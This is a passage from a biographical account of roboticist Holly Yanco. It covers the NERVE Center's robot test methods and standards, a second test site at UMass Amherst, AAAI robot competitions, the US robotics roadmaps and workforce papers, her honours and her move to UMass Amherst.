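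The centre's tools have spread more widely than its test results. Norton says in *Development and Validation of Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Test Methods* that about 200 kits of the YCB Object Set, a collection of common objects for grasping experiments, had gone to users around the world. The centre had also sent 29 of NIST's assembly task boards, which give robots standard parts such as gears and nuts to fit together, to six countries. These figures, from 2020 or later, show demand for the benchmarks, although NIST designed the boards and the centre distributed them and helped test them.

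Published standards are the strongest evidence of the NERVE Center's influence. The center states that its projects form the basis for ASTM test methods for response robots, industrial robots and exoskeletons. The clearest case is a test of grip strength, which Yanco and Norton published in 2020 with Joe Falco and other NIST researchers. A robot hand squeezes a cylinder or block made in two halves, and sensors measure the force between the halves.

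Norton was also working with Falco that year on a proposed standard for robot grippers (Calli, Falco and colleagues, 2020, *IEEE Standards Study Group*). He worked on round-robin testing, in which several laboratories run the same test to see whether their results agree. In 2022 ASTM formed a group on grasping, which started from NIST's draft methods (ASTM International, 2022). The group has published a standard for the split measuring device, F3756-26. The standards for grip strength and for the assembly boards are still listed as drafts on ASTM International's *Subcommittee F45.05 on Grasping and Manipulation*.

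This suggests that the NERVE Center has influenced how people test robot hands, through a method it developed with NIST.

### A second site at Amherst

Yanco now co-directs the centre from UMass Amherst with Norton, who is at UMass Lowell. In January 2026 the Massachusetts Technology Collaborative (MassTech), a state development agency, invited bids for grants to build shared robotics facilities under its *RoboBench* (2026). On 20 August the state awarded UMass Amherst $2 million to open a second NERVE site in partnership with UMass Lowell. The award was one of four, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Economic Development's *Healey-Driscoll Administration Awards $6.6 Million to Grow Massachusetts Robotics Industry* (2026).

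The Amherst site will test robots for farming, work in water, infrastructure inspection, health care and footwear. Yanco chose these subjects to suit the strengths of the campus, and most of the partners that UMass Amherst names are its own departments and institutes:

- The Stockbridge School of Agriculture and UMass Extension will help test farm robots.
- The Gloucester Marine Station and the Sustainable Engineering Laboratories will help with aquatic robots.
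- The University of Massachusetts Transportation Center and the civil engineering department will work on inspection.
- The kinesiology department, the Institute for Applied Life Sciences and the Elaine Marieb Center for Nursing and Engineering Innovation will help with health-care testing.

The grant will pay for laboratory equipment and portable equipment that staff can take into the field. Developers will have a single point of contact for finding test sites across Massachusetts, which extends the original aim of saving them a long journey. The funding is in place, but the university's announcement describes the site's work as still to come and gives no opening date.

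## Service to the field, honours and the move to UMass Amherst

Yanco became involved in AAAI's mobile robot competitions while still a doctoral student at MIT. She later helped oversee her field's main conference and advised on how the United States should fund robotics.

### Robot competitions

In 1997 the AAAI competition added an event in which robots worked as waiters. As Yanco recounts in *The "Hors d'oeuvres, Anyone?" Event*, five teams entered. After a preliminary round to judge safety, the robots served snacks at the conference's opening reception.

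By 2002 Yanco was general chair of the whole competition, with Tucker Balch of the Georgia Institute of Technology. It took place in Edmonton, Canada, and AAAI lists three contests:

- In the Robot Challenge, a robot started at the entrance to the conference centre. It had to find the registration desk, register, do any volunteer duties it received and arrive in a hall at a set time to give a talk.
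- In Robot Host, robots served desserts at an afternoon festival and gave out information during the breaks.
- In Robot Rescue, robots searched for victims and directed human rescuers to them. Teams could drive their robots remotely, let them act alone or combine the two.

Each contest had its own chairs. Mark Micire, then at the University of South Florida, was one of the three for the rescue event, and he later worked with Yanco. Teams that accepted travel money had to present their work at a workshop on the last day and write a research paper within a month, so that other groups could learn from their methods.

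The robot GRACE, entered by Carnegie Mellon University and four partners, won two of the four judges' awards in the Robot Challenge, one for human-computer interaction and one for recovering from its own errors. Yanco was helping to run the competition and also studying it. The rescue event was the first that she, Drury and Scholtz observed for their research on operators.

The rescue contest had some practical value beyond research. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, teams that had competed that year took their robots to the World Trade Center and offered to help with the search, according to AAAI. The contest had evidently brought together people and machines ready to go to a real disaster, though this is little evidence of how well the robots searched.

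### The conference steering committee

In 2013, Yanco was elected to a three-year term as co-chair of the steering committee that oversees the field's main conference, the ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, and the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction*.

A steering committee usually oversees a conference's long-term direction, while a different group organises each year's meeting. The election shows that other HRI researchers trusted Yanco, but Aguirre, who reports it, does not credit her with any particular change to the conference or journal. He adds that she worked with the Devens Inter-Operability Playground and Joint Base Cape Cod to create a network of robot-testing sites for Massachusetts companies and researchers.

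### The US robotics roadmap

Yanco served on the council of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) from 2020 until July 2025. The CCC, part of the Computing Research Association (CRA), helps researchers agree on long-term goals and then takes those goals to funding agencies. Gill (2025), in *A Heartfelt Thank You to CCC Council Members Rotating Off*, describes her as active in everything the council did on robotics. She also helped organise a workshop in 2021 and a session on using technology to improve mental health. Early in her term she belonged to a task force that covered robotics and ageing in place, according to the CCC. AI-CARING also works on ageing in place.

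Her largest task for the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) was the national robotics roadmap, in which researchers recommend what the government should fund. The first edition appeared in 2009 and, according to the CCC, played a key part in creating the National Robotics Initiative. That federal programme began in 2011 with four agencies and more than $100 million a year, so researchers had good reason to think a roadmap could influence policy.

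Henrik Christensen of the University of California San Diego led the later editions. Yanco was third author of the 2020 edition, *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (Christensen, Amato et al., 2020). It has a chapter on shared infrastructure, including agreed benchmarks and open test sites. These are close to the aims of the NERVE Center and of Yanco's later COMPARE project, but the long author list makes it hard to tell who contributed what.

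The government ended the National Robotics Initiative in May 2022. The CCC normally waits four years between editions, but it decided to publish a shorter update in April 2023, with Yanco and Christensen as editors. They received 41 contributions, held a public discussion at the AAAI conference in Washington and asked the contributors to review the draft.

The main concern in the update was that some researchers no longer had an obvious place to apply for money. According to CRA's *The CCC Releases Mid-cycle Update to the US National Robotics Roadmap* (2023), the National Science Foundation had replaced the initiative with a programme for complete robot systems, which might not suit someone who worked only on perception or planning. The Department of Defense mostly funded robotics for specific missions, and the National Institutes of Health funded it for clinical purposes.

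Yanco and Christensen, in *Mid-Cycle National Roadmap Update*, a set of slides about the document, list its recommendations:

- The government should invest more in robotics research and development.
- A unified programme should make it simpler to apply for funding.
- Funding should cover everything from single components to whole systems, and every stage from basic research to practical use.
- The country needs more infrastructure and test facilities.
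- Policymakers should consider what legal framework would allow people to deploy robots.

Yanco ran a test facility, so she stood to benefit from the fourth recommendation. She had also learned over ten years why companies and universities wanted such facilities.

Soon afterwards, Yanco, Christensen and Ann Drobnis organised a workshop to begin work on the next full edition. She then joined the 12-member team that spent a weekend in San Diego turning about 120 short papers and the results of three regional workshops into a single document. The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) repeats the call for a joint funding programme and adds that researchers should be able to apply to all the agencies through one portal. It argues that agencies too often reject a proposal because it fits their own programme poorly, even if another agency might have wanted it.

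The 2024 edition also recommends a working group of federal agencies, so that lessons from robots in use quickly reach the people funding research. Another recommendation is that Congress revive its robotics caucus, which had been inactive since May 2019. The other main recommendations are more help for companies that develop or adopt robots, and more training for workers.

Both documents use international rankings to argue that the United States is falling behind. The 2023 announcement ranks the country seventh in the use of manufacturing robots, and the 2024 roadmap ranks it tenth in adoption. The rankings may not use the same measure, and neither shows how good American robotics research is, so they support the recommendations about industry better than those about basic research.

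The government has not yet adopted the central proposal. In 2026, *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month*, from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, still described the United States as managing without a government-led strategy. It attributed the difficulty to how federal money is distributed rather than to a shortage of it. That supports Yanco and Christensen's case for a unified programme but weakens their case for a bigger budget.

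### Two papers on the workforce

Yanco also co-wrote *Robotics Enabling the Workforce*, a 2020 CCC paper that called for research into how robots can best complement people at work. It asked for investment in basic research, technology development, education from school to university, and lifelong learning. It predicted that this investment would bring a larger economy, more skilled middle-class jobs and supply chains that could withstand a pandemic.

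Five years later, she was first author of a more detailed paper, *Imperative for Educating the Next Generation Robotics Technology Workforce* (Yanco, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025). It matches each recommendation to a gap in American education.

| Gap | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| School robotics programmes often meet after class and cost extra, so they reach few children | A national campaign to make robotics part of the ordinary curriculum, with training for teachers |
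| Companies run paid training mainly near their existing factories | National training centres, which existing institutions could host |
| Many colleges cannot afford to develop robotics courses | Incentives for universities with the expertise to share materials and train other teachers |
| High schools and community colleges need equipment for practical work | Public robotics laboratories spread across the country |
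| Automation will change or remove existing jobs | A national retraining programme with financial support and flexible hours |

The paper also recommends incentives for companies to work with schools and non-profit groups, such as by offering apprenticeships. It points out that a simple robot can cost as little as a graphing calculator. But teachers' time is likely to cost schools far more than the robots, and the paper gives no budget for its recommendations and does not rank them.

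The paper's evidence on retraining is also thin. It cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than half of the world's workers might need new skills by 2025, the year the paper appeared, but includes no figures on whether the forecast was coming true. The case for better access to robotics teaching is stronger because it doesn't depend on how quickly automation spreads.

### DARPA's study group

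In August 2024 Yanco joined DARPA's Information Science and Technology (ISAT) Study Group, whose members help the agency identify new directions for computing research. In *CCC Council Member Holly Yanco Joins DAPRA ISAT Group* (Jean-Charles, 2024), she said she wanted to work with people who knew about areas she hadn't explored. She also hoped to see how another organisation plans future research, having done similar work for the CCC. The announcement came before she started, so it doesn't cover her contributions to the group.

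### Honours

Yanco's honours recognise her teaching and service as well as her research. The main ones, apart from her Distinguished University Professor title at Lowell, are listed below.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Faculty Award for the Advancement of Teaching and Learning in the Sciences | UMass Lowell | Teaching, according to the award's title |
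| 2013 | Women to Watch | *Mass High Tech*, a technology business publication | None given in UMass Lowell's report of the award |
| 2021 | Fellow | AAAI | Contributions to HRI, and leadership in education and broadening participation |
| 2023 | Fellow | American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | Contributions to HRI, and leadership in the scientific community |

AAAI elected Yanco as one of its ten new fellows in 2021. It cited three of the ten for work on human-robot interaction, the others being Ayanna Howard and Odest Chadwicke Jenkins, who later worked with Yanco on the 2025 workforce paper. AAAI members nominate candidates, who have usually made important contributions to artificial intelligence for at least ten years, and a committee of nine existing fellows considers them.

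In its citation, AAAI credited Yanco with "foundational contributions to the field of human-robot interaction". The other nine citations that year all use the word "significant". AAAI had described the work of Cynthia Breazeal, who studies social robots, as foundational the year before. One adjective is weak evidence, but it suggests that the committee saw Yanco as one of the people who established the field.

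Yanco was elected a lifetime fellow of the AAAS in the class of 2023, which had 502 members. UMass Lowell announced her election in April 2024. Some pages date the fellowship to 2023 and others to 2024.

### The move to Amherst

In August 2025 UMass Amherst announced that Yanco would join its engineering faculty in September as a Distinguished Professor, subject to final approval by the university's trustees. Her UMass Amherst profile now lists the title without that condition. She is a Distinguished Professor of mechanical and industrial engineering and also in the Manning College of Information and Computer Sciences, and has an office and laboratory on the Amherst campus.

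She also remains co-director of the NERVE Center. UMass Amherst described her the same way in 2026 when it announced the centre's second site, and that appears to be the latest announcement about her posts.

Several university pages suggest otherwise, mostly because they are old. UMass Lowell's announcement of her AAAS fellowship says that she directs the NERVE Center and leads the Miner School, as she did in April 2024. The university's newer staff page calls her a researcher and the centre's co-director because she still works with Norton, though Lowell is no longer her main employer.

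The heading of the Amherst profile gives her current titles, but the biography underneath still calls her a Distinguished University Professor and chair at Lowell. Someone probably copied an older biography onto the new page without changing the first sentence. The August 2025 announcement refers to her directing the NERVE Center in the past tense, which could easily mislead readers into thinking she had left the centre altogether.

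Yanco explained the move in an interview with Heater, held before she left Lowell and published in December 2025. UMass Amherst had asked her to help expand its robotics programme, and she saw this as an exciting chance to do something new. The move also gave her a reason to take up farm robots. Amherst is a land-grant university, one of the institutions the US government supported with land in the 19th century to teach practical subjects such as agriculture. For about 70 years it was the Massachusetts Agricultural College.

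She is particularly interested in small family farms, which have less money to spend on a machine than the large industrial farms of the Midwest and probably no specialist to run it. A robot that is difficult to operate may therefore be of little use to them. Yanco and Christensen had already identified these needs in their roadmap slides, whose notes on agriculture include small scale, robustness, simple programming and cost. She also wants to work on underwater robots, using the university's marine station in Gloucester.

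These were plans when she gave the interview. The second NERVE site will test agricultural robots, but the university's announcement does not mention small farms. Yanco also expects the site to help students at both campuses through joint projects and research exchanges.

Heater also asked Yanco why she had stayed in academia when many well-known robotics professors have started companies. She said she enjoys working on many different things and that a company would mean "putting everything down on one thing". Her former students have gone to work at a range of companies, and she thinks they have spread ideas from her lab. She did not rule out founding a company, but said she had not yet found an idea that made her feel she had to.
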